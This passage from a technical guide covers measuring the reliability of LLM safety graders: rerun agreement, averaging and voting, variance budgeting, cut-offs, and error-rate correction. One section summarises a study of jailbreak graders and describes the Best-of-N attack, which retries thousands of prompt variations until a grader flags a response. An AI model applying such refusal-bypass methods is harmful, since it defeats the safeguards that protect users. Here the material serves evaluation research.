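
A team can also combine the runs into a more reliable result. The Spearman–Brown formula, which Stanford AIMS Lab uses to show how longer tests become more reliable, gives the reliability of the average of K verdicts:

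reliability of the average = Kκ / [1 + (K − 1)κ].

For five runs of the grader in the running example, the reliability of the averaged verdict is 2.22 / 2.78 = 0.80. Averaging raises reliability because it reduces the noise within items but leaves the variance between items unchanged. In the example, the variance between items was 0.04 and the noise within items was 0.05. Averaging five verdicts divides the noise by five, so the reliability is 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. Two runs would give 0.62 and ten would give 0.89. The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, and averaging does not correct mistakes that the grader makes every time.

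The 0.80 applies to the average of the five runs, which is a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.4 for an item flagged in two of them. It doesn't apply to a yes/no verdict that the team derives from those runs, commonly by flagging an item if most runs flag it or if any run does.

| Chance of a flag in one run | Majority of five flags it | At least one of five flags it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | under 0.1% | 5% |
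| 5% | 0.1% | 23% |
| 20% | 6% | 67% |
| 50% | 50% | 97% |
| 80% | 94% | over 99.9% |

A majority vote almost never flags items that single runs rarely flag, while the "any run" rule flags them roughly three to five times as often as a single run does. The two rules are effectively different graders with different flag rates. The "any run" rule also becomes stricter with every extra run, so its results from three runs and from ten are not comparable.

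Whether voting makes the verdicts more repeatable depends on how the grader's uncertainty is spread across items. The next table compares two graders that both have a κ of 0.44 and a flag rate of 10 percent on 200 items. Grader A flags each of 40 items half the time and never flags the rest. Grader B always flags 9 items, flags each of another 111 a tenth of the time, and never flags the rest. The percentages are flag rates.

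| | Average of five | Majority of five | Any of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A | 0.80 | 0.44 (10%) | 0.96 (19%) |
| Grader B | 0.80 | 0.90 (5%) | 0.32 (27%) |

The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.80 for both graders. Majority voting removes nearly all of grader B's inconsistency but none of grader A's, because the majority of five coin tosses is still a coin toss. The "any run" rule does the opposite, helping grader A but not grader B. A team that plans to use a voting rule should therefore measure that rule's repeatability directly, by comparing its results on separate batches of runs.

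### How many runs a majority needs

*The Coin Flip Judge?* used its 50 trials on each of 29 tasks to measure how quickly a majority verdict stabilizes. The two answers in each task were deliberately close in quality, so these tasks were harder than an ordinary set. The paper's flip rate is the share of trials that differ from a task's most common verdict. It averaged 13.3 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9 percent for GPT-4.1-mini, but a few tasks accounted for most of the flips, so the medians were only 4 and 6 percent. At temperature 0, with ten trials per task, the averages fell to 2.8 and 7.9 percent.

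The paper then drew smaller numbers of trials at random from the 50 and checked how often their majority matched the majority of all 50.

| Tasks | Trials for a 90% match | Trials for a 95% match |
|---|---|---|
| All 29 | 3 | 11 |
| 14 with flip rates under 10% | 1 | 3 |
| 15 with flip rates of 10% or more | 15 | more than 50 |

A single trial matched the 50-trial reference 86.6 percent of the time. The often-quoted figure of 11 trials averages tasks that mostly need three or fewer with tasks for which 50 are not enough. The abstract gives 15 trials as the number needed for 95 percent on the difficult tasks, but the detailed results give 15 as the number for 90 percent. The match rates are slightly too high because the smaller samples come from the same 50 trials as the reference.

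An item needs more runs the closer the grader's rate of flagging it is to 50 percent. If the grader flags an item 20 percent of the time, a majority of seven runs gives the more common verdict 97 percent of the time. At 40 percent, it takes about 65 runs to reach 95 percent. At 50 percent, neither verdict is more common, and a count such as "flagged in 26 of 50 runs" describes the item better than a yes or no.

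It makes sense, then, to run more repeats on items whose verdicts vary. *The Coin Flip Judge?* suggests 5 to 10 trials on every item, followed by 20 to 50 on the ambiguous ones. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (2026) presents an algorithm that divides a fixed number of calls among items to minimize the largest error in any item's estimated score. A team that repeats some items more than others should calculate alpha only from the first few runs, which cover every item equally. Otherwise the erratic items contribute more verdicts than the steady ones and lower alpha.

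### Dividing a budget between items, prompts, models and runs

The best division depends on what the team wants to estimate. If it wants the overall flag rate, the variance with n items and r runs is

[Var(p) + noise / r] / n.

With the values from the running example, one run on 1,000 items gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points, and five runs on 200 items give 1.6. Both take 1,000 calls. The noise adds the same amount to the error either way, as *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) points out for a fixed budget, but using more items reduces the error from variance between items. Adding new items is therefore better than repeating runs, as long as the team has more items.

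Generalizability theory extends this reasoning to prompts and models. The team first grades a set of items under several prompts, with several models, several times each. From these verdicts it estimates how much variance comes from each source, including interactions, such as two models disagreeing about which items are worse. It then calculates how reliable any planned combination would be. For ranking items, the coefficient is

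item variance / (item variance + error),

where the error is the sum of four parts:

- item × prompt variance, divided by the number of prompts
- item × model variance, divided by the number of models
- item × prompt × model variance, divided by the number of prompts times models
- run noise, divided by the total number of calls per item.

Extra runs reduce only the last part. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates this with simulated scores from 0 to 5 for 120 pieces of writing by language learners, using four prompts, three models and five runs. Alpha between reruns of the same prompt and model was about 0.93. The coefficient for generalising from a single call to other prompts and models was only 0.74, and reaching 0.93 required several prompts and several models.

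| Prompts × models × runs | Calls per item | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

The item variance was 1.089, and the three interaction variances added up to 0.278. With one prompt and one model, the coefficient therefore could not exceed 1.089 / (1.089 + 0.278) = 0.80, even with unlimited reruns. These values come from a simulation, so a real grader's may be quite different. The coefficients in the table matter only to a team that wants its conclusions to hold for other prompts or models. If the team cares only about the verdicts this one grader would give on a rerun, 0.93 is the right figure.

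Messing (2026) applied the theory to real safety verdicts in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. Three models graded 141 responses, about 94 percent of them safe, to prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate. The choice of grading model, including its interactions with items and prompts, accounted for 73 percent of the variance of the average verdict over the whole set, and noise between reruns for less than half a percent. Using three prompts and three models instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49 percent but require nine times as many grading calls. Using five prompts, three models and eight runs would cut it by only another 5 percent and require 120 times as many calls as the single-prompt, single-model design.

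Rerun noise nearly vanishes here because it averages out over 141 items. Messing notes that it is a large component for individual items, so a team that acts on single flags can't ignore it. Adding items does not remove the variance that comes from the grading model. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes this point about comparisons between AI systems, where only more grading models can reduce the error that arises when grading models favour different systems. A confidence interval that omits this error narrows as the number of items grows, which makes it more likely to miss the right value.

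Estimates from a handful of models or prompts are rough. In Kishore's simulation, the variance due to some models being stricter than others was 0.077, with a confidence interval from 0.020 to 4.136. The interval is this wide because the simulation used only three models. Prompts are easier to add than models, and Kishore recommends six to ten wordings. When Messing dropped each of the three grading models in turn, the share of variance due to the choice of model stayed between 68 and 83 percent. This result supports the ranking of the sources of error more than any exact percentage.

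## Using the result to decide about an evaluation

In the running example, the repeat study of 200 responses gave raw agreement of 90 percent, an alpha of 0.45 and positive agreement of 50 percent. Whether the grader is good enough depends on how the team will use its verdicts, because different uses depend on different figures.

| What the team wants to do | Figure to check | Running example |
|---|---|---|
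| Act on one flagged response | Positive agreement | 50% |
| Report how many of these responses the grader flags | Rerun error of the flag rate | 1.6 percentage points |
| Find out which kinds of prompt lead to flags | Alpha or kappa | 0.45 |
| Choose between two graders | Alpha and error rates on the same items | Needs a second grader and human labels |
| Say how many responses are harmful | Miss rate and false alarm rate | Needs human labels |

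*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* has a similar table for graders that check answers against a list of criteria. In that table, answering any question about the grader itself requires either human labels or several wordings of the grading prompt.

### Acting on a single flag

A team might delete a flagged response from its training data, suspend the user who prompted it, or send it to a human reviewer. In the running example, a second run would repeat only half the flags. If a single flag is enough to trigger a consequence such as suspension, the team should require a second flag or a human check first.

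Human reviewers can discard false alarms, so the bigger problem for them is the responses that a single run doesn't flag. Each run flagged 20 of the 30 responses that the two runs flagged between them. A third run would flag about five new ones if the grader flags each of 40 borderline responses half the time, or about nine if it always flags nine responses and flags each of another 111 a tenth of the time.

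### Reporting a flag rate

A team that only wants to report the flag rate for a fixed set of responses can ignore kappa. The noise per item is half the disagreement between two runs, so

standard deviation of the flag rate = √[disagreement / (2 × number of items)].

With 1,000 items and 10 percent disagreement, this is √(0.10 / 2,000), or 0.7 percentage points. This value is the same at every flag rate in the next table, although kappa ranges from 0.80 to 0.

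| Flag rate | Kappa | Variation between reruns on the same 1,000 items | Variation between samples of 1,000 new items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| 10% | 0.44 | 0.7 points | 0.9 points |
| 5.3% | 0 | 0.7 points | 0.7 points |

The last column applies to a team that wants its flag rate to hold for other prompts of the same kind. This column already includes rerun noise. Neither column includes the effect of a model update, which can shift many verdicts in the same direction.

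The random grader in the bottom row has a flag rate as reproducible as those in the other rows, but its rate doesn't measure anything about the chatbot. A small rerun error therefore shows only that another run would give a similar flag rate.

For the 200 responses, the standard deviation is 1.6 percentage points, or about three responses. Both runs flagged exactly 20, the most allowed, so the chatbot could easily pass or fail a third run. With the same amount of disagreement, the grader would have to flag about 15 responses on average for the chatbot to pass 95 percent of reruns.

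### Finding out what goes with a flag

Reliability matters more when a team looks for patterns, such as whether longer conversations attract more flags. Noise weakens the correlation between the verdicts and any trait of the items. *We need to talk about reliability*, a paper on test-retest studies, gives the standard formula:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the verdicts × reliability of the trait measurement).

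A computer can count the turns in a conversation without error, so the second reliability is 1. With a kappa of 0.44, the square root is 0.67, and a true correlation of 0.30 would appear as 0.20 on average. Noisy measurements also make individual results vary more, so a small study can still overestimate a correlation.

Detecting the weaker correlation requires more data. *Internal Consistency Does Not Validate an LLM-Assisted Nutrition Pipeline*, an audit of a system that estimates nutrients from meal descriptions, uses a common formula for the sample size that gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation. By this formula, a correlation of 0.30 requires 85 items and a correlation of 0.20 requires 194. Averaging five runs of the grader, which raises reliability to 0.80, would reduce the 194 items to about 107.

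Comparing flagged with unflagged responses shrinks differences further, because the verdict now defines the groups. The difference is multiplied by the reliability, not its square root. Suppose responses that the grader always flags are 90 words longer than those it never flags, and length rises steadily with the chance of a flag. In a single run, the flagged responses will then average only 40 words longer than the unflagged ones. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* covers the related problem of comparing patients with controls when the diagnoses are unreliable.

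These formulas describe the grader's tendency to flag. Finding which traits are associated with actual harm also requires accounting for the grader's mistakes. Thompson and Walter connected kappa to the odds ratio, which here is the odds of harm with a trait divided by the odds without it. The next table shows how a grader with a 5 percent error rate would affect this ratio if half of the prompts use role-play.

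| Unsafe with role-play | Unsafe without | Kappa | True odds ratio | Odds ratio from the flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64% | 36% | 0.81 | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 3% | 1% | 0.25 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

The low kappa is a correct sign that the flags hide most of the association. But kappa is a reliable sign of this only if errors are independent between runs and equally likely with and without role-play. If the grader repeated its errors exactly, kappa would be 1 but the odds ratio would still be 1.3. If the grader made more wrong flags with role-play than without, the flags could show an association where none existed.

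### Choosing between graders

To compare two graders' alphas, the team needs both graders to judge the same items, since alpha depends on the items as much as on the grader. The team can use the bootstrap to check whether a difference in alpha could be due to chance, drawing the same items for both graders in each resample.

A higher alpha still doesn't mean that a grader is better. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, favours Youden's J, which is 1 minus the miss rate minus the false alarm rate. The miss rate is the share of harmful responses that the grader clears (a false accept), and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags (a false reject). J does not depend on how common harmful responses are, as long as the two error rates stay the same.

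Two of the earlier graders had a kappa of 0.25 on the set with 2 percent unsafe items. The first, which makes 5 percent errors of each kind, has a J of 0.90, while the second, which catches a quarter of the unsafe responses and never flags a safe one, has a J of 0.25. The first is clearly better for finding responses that people should read. The second may be better for automatic suspensions, because all of its flags are correct, compared with 28 percent for the first. J weights both error rates equally, so the team can't choose between the graders on J alone.

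### The usual cut-offs

Many researchers judge a coefficient by a label or a pass mark. The most popular labels come from *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data* (Landis and Koch, 1977), which analysed how two neurologists sorted patient records into four categories, from certain to doubtful multiple sclerosis. The neurologists agreed on 43 percent of 149 records from Winnipeg and 48 percent of 69 from New Orleans. The kappas were 0.21 and 0.30, both labelled "fair". Landis and Koch called their divisions "clearly arbitrary" and offered them as benchmarks for discussing that example.

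Krippendorff's cut-offs for alpha come from content analysis, in which people sort texts into categories. Researchers commonly rely on data with an alpha of at least 0.800, draw only tentative conclusions between 0.667 and 0.800, and discard anything lower. The minimum is supposed to be higher when a wrong conclusion would have more serious consequences, but researchers often overlook this qualification. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had three models grade 200 samples. It accepted an alpha of 0.68 for factual correctness in question answering and rejected 0.55 for the same measure in summaries. The accepted value exceeds 0.667 by about 0.01, far less than the expected sampling error with 200 samples.

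A third convention, 0.7, comes from psychological testing. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to a related reliability measure and treats low values as a sign that a model is fundamentally unable to grade. But *A standard for test reliability in group research* argues that although low reliability weakens correlations, this does not justify a fixed standard of 0.70 or 0.80, because a larger sample can compensate.

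The main objection to a fixed cut-off for safety graders is that the error rate it allows varies greatly between sets of responses. The next table shows the highest error rate at which a grader could still pass, assuming that it misses unsafe responses at the same rate as it flags safe ones and that its errors are independent between runs.

| Share of items that are unsafe | Highest error rate for alpha of 0.667 | Highest error rate for alpha of 0.800 |
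|---|---|---|
| 50% | 9.2% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| 2% | 1.0% | 0.5% |

With a pass mark of 0.800, a grader can therefore make about eleven times as many errors on a balanced set as on one with 2 percent unsafe items and still pass. A useful grader can also fail. If a grader has a 5 percent error rate and 200 of 10,000 responses are unsafe, alpha is only 0.25. But the grader would flag 680 responses, including 190 of the 200 unsafe ones, so people could find those 190 without reading the other 9,320 responses.

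It makes more sense to base the requirement on the decision and set it before running the study. A team that suspends users might require a second run to repeat 95 percent of the first run's flags. A team that applies a pass/fail rule might require reruns to give the same result 95 percent of the time. The textbook section *Assessing agreement using Cohen’s kappa* likewise says that what counts as good agreement depends on the use.

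### When a repeatable grader is wrong

No level of self-agreement shows that the verdicts are right, as Norman and colleagues found with position bias. To find errors that persist across runs, people have to label some of the items.

The team should then report the miss rate and false alarm rate separately, and for each criterion if there are several. In Zhu's study, Claude Haiku 4.5 got 4.72 percent of verdicts wrong, nearly always by crediting answers with points they had left out. It did this for 10.4 percent of the missing points, but overlooked only 0.1 percent of the points the answers contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a team with these figures would know which lines to rewrite.

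The error rates also make it possible to correct the flag rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978:

share of harmful responses = (flag rate − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate).

For the grader with 5 percent errors and a flag rate of 6.8 percent, this gives 0.018 / 0.90 = 2 percent, the true share. In practice the team has to estimate the error rates from labelled items, which takes many labels when harm is rare. If people labelled 200 safe and 200 unsafe responses, the corrected 2 percent would have a standard error of 1.7 points. Nearly all of this comes from uncertainty about the false alarm rate, so labelling 380 safe and 20 unsafe responses instead would reduce the standard error to 1.3 points. Reducing it to 0.5 points would take about 3,300 labelled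 safe responses. Lee and colleagues provide a method for dividing the labels between safe and unsafe responses, starting with a small pilot.

A grader's error rates on one chatbot's responses may not apply to another's. Fiedler had Gemma 4 31B grade two models' answers to exam questions. In mathematics, J was 0.64 for one model's answers and 0.67 for the other's, but in biology it was 0.18 and 0.53. Using the error rates from one model's answers for both models can lead to a confident conclusion that the worse model is better, as happened in one of Fiedler's comparisons. A team that compares chatbots should therefore label responses from each.

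Labels can show that a grader is wrong but not why. To test for a particular bias, the team can change one feature that shouldn't affect the verdict and count how many more verdicts change than in an ordinary rerun. An apologetic opening is a good feature to test because Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that it could shift graders' preferences by up to 98 percent.

### Two studies with human labels

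*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested safety graders on responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. It used 100 harmful requests from HarmBench and five attack methods on four open models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. The StrongREJECT grader first picked out the responses it classified as harmful. People then rated 6,642 of these from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful.

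The paper compared the ratings with the verdicts of four other graders: Aegis-Guard, the HarmBench classifier, JailJudge and LlamaGuard-3. On a balanced subset of 2,746 responses, where guessing would be right half the time, many results were close to chance. For example, the HarmBench classifier correctly judged 45 percent of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to direct requests and 58 percent of the larger Gemma model's.

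These accuracies would understate how well the graders do in an ordinary evaluation. People labelled only responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, which removed most of the easy refusals and kept harmless responses that at least one grader had wrongly flagged. The design also can't show how many harmful responses StrongREJECT missed. The four graders are specialised and fairly old, so the results may not apply to current frontier models.

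The selection is more informative about StrongREJECT's own flags. The paper counts 1,437 harmful and 5,205 harmless responses but reverses their shares, giving 78 percent as harmful and 22 percent as harmless. If the counts are correct, only 22 percent of the flags that people checked were right.

Some attacks benefit from false alarms. "Best-of-N" tries up to 10,000 variations of a prompt and counts as successful if a grader flags any of the responses. A grader with a false alarm rate of 1 percent would flag at least one of 100 harmless responses 63 percent of the time if its errors were independent. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards. They recommend collecting several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at the first.

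Agreement between different graders did not solve the problem. On some requests, the four graders were nearly unanimous and mostly wrong. Three of them were right on 51 to 59 percent of responses overall, but on only 17 to 30 percent of those that all the other graders had misjudged. If the graders' errors had been independent, their accuracy would not have dropped like this.

The results were better in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*. Four chatbots each answered 16 messages written to resemble those of people with psychosis. Two people each judged the 64 responses on seven yes/no criteria, giving 448 verdicts per person, and then settled their disagreements. Their kappa before settling them was 0.80, which the paper calls "almost perfect" in one place and "substantial" in another.

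Three graders answered the same questions at temperature 0 with 25 different seeds. Their average kappas with the human consensus were 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three reached 0.74, so voting did not improve on the best grader. These averages don't measure how consistent each grader's verdicts were across seeds.

Combining criteria can inflate kappa. Suppose 90 percent of responses meet one criterion and 10 percent meet another, and a grader ignores the responses but says "yes" at random at those two rates. It would match the human labels 82 percent of the time on each criterion. Kappa would be 0 for each criterion separately but 0.64 for the two combined, because the combined kappa counts saying "yes" more often on the criterion that is usually met as agreement beyond chance.

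The results for single criteria are therefore more useful. Gemini matched the consensus perfectly on whether a response failed to suggest professional help. The majority vote had a kappa of 0.34 on whether a response embellished a delusion, and with 64 responses, the interval around that value is at least as wide as about 0.1 to 0.6. The study supports using Gemini to check whether similar responses fail to suggest professional help, but it does not support using the majority vote to detect embellished delusions. The human raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training, so even perfect agreement with them would not show that a verdict is clinically correct.

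### A report for the 200 responses

If the team kept everything the same between runs and received every verdict, a full report of the running example could read as follows.

> One grader judged the same 200 saved responses twice on the same day, with the same model version, prompt and settings. No verdicts were missing. Ten responses were flagged in both runs, each run flagged 10 more that the other did not, and neither flagged the remaining 170. The flag rate was 10 percent in both runs. Raw agreement was 90 percent, compared with 82 percent expected by chance. Alpha was 0.45 (95 percent interval 0.24 to 0.65) and positive agreement was 50 percent (31 to 69 percent). Between reruns, the flag rate would vary with a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. Nobody has checked the verdicts against human labels.

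The team would also publish the prompt, the settings and a description of how it chose the responses. The next table lists the conclusions that the report does and does not support.

| Conclusion | Supported? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The grader responds to something in the items | Yes | The interval for alpha excludes 0 |
| The grader flags roughly 10 percent of these responses | Yes | A third run would probably flag between 12 and 28 |
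| The chatbot passes the limit of 20 flags | No | Both runs were exactly at the limit |
| A single flag justifies automatic action | No | Another run would repeat only about half of the flags |
| A chatbot with 25 flags is worse | No | Rerun noise alone gives the difference between two such counts a standard deviation of about 4.5 |
| About 10 percent of the responses are harmful | No | This requires human labels |

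To answer the last question, people could label the 30 responses that at least one run flagged and a random 60 of the other 170. Suppose they find that all 10 responses flagged twice are harmful, along with 6 of the 20 flagged once and none of the 60. On average, 13 of the 20 flags in each run were then correct. At least 16 responses are harmful, and the 110 unlabelled ones could plausibly contain up to 6 more. The total is therefore between 16 and 22, so the team still wouldn't know whether it exceeds a limit of 20. In a set this small, they can label the other 110 too.
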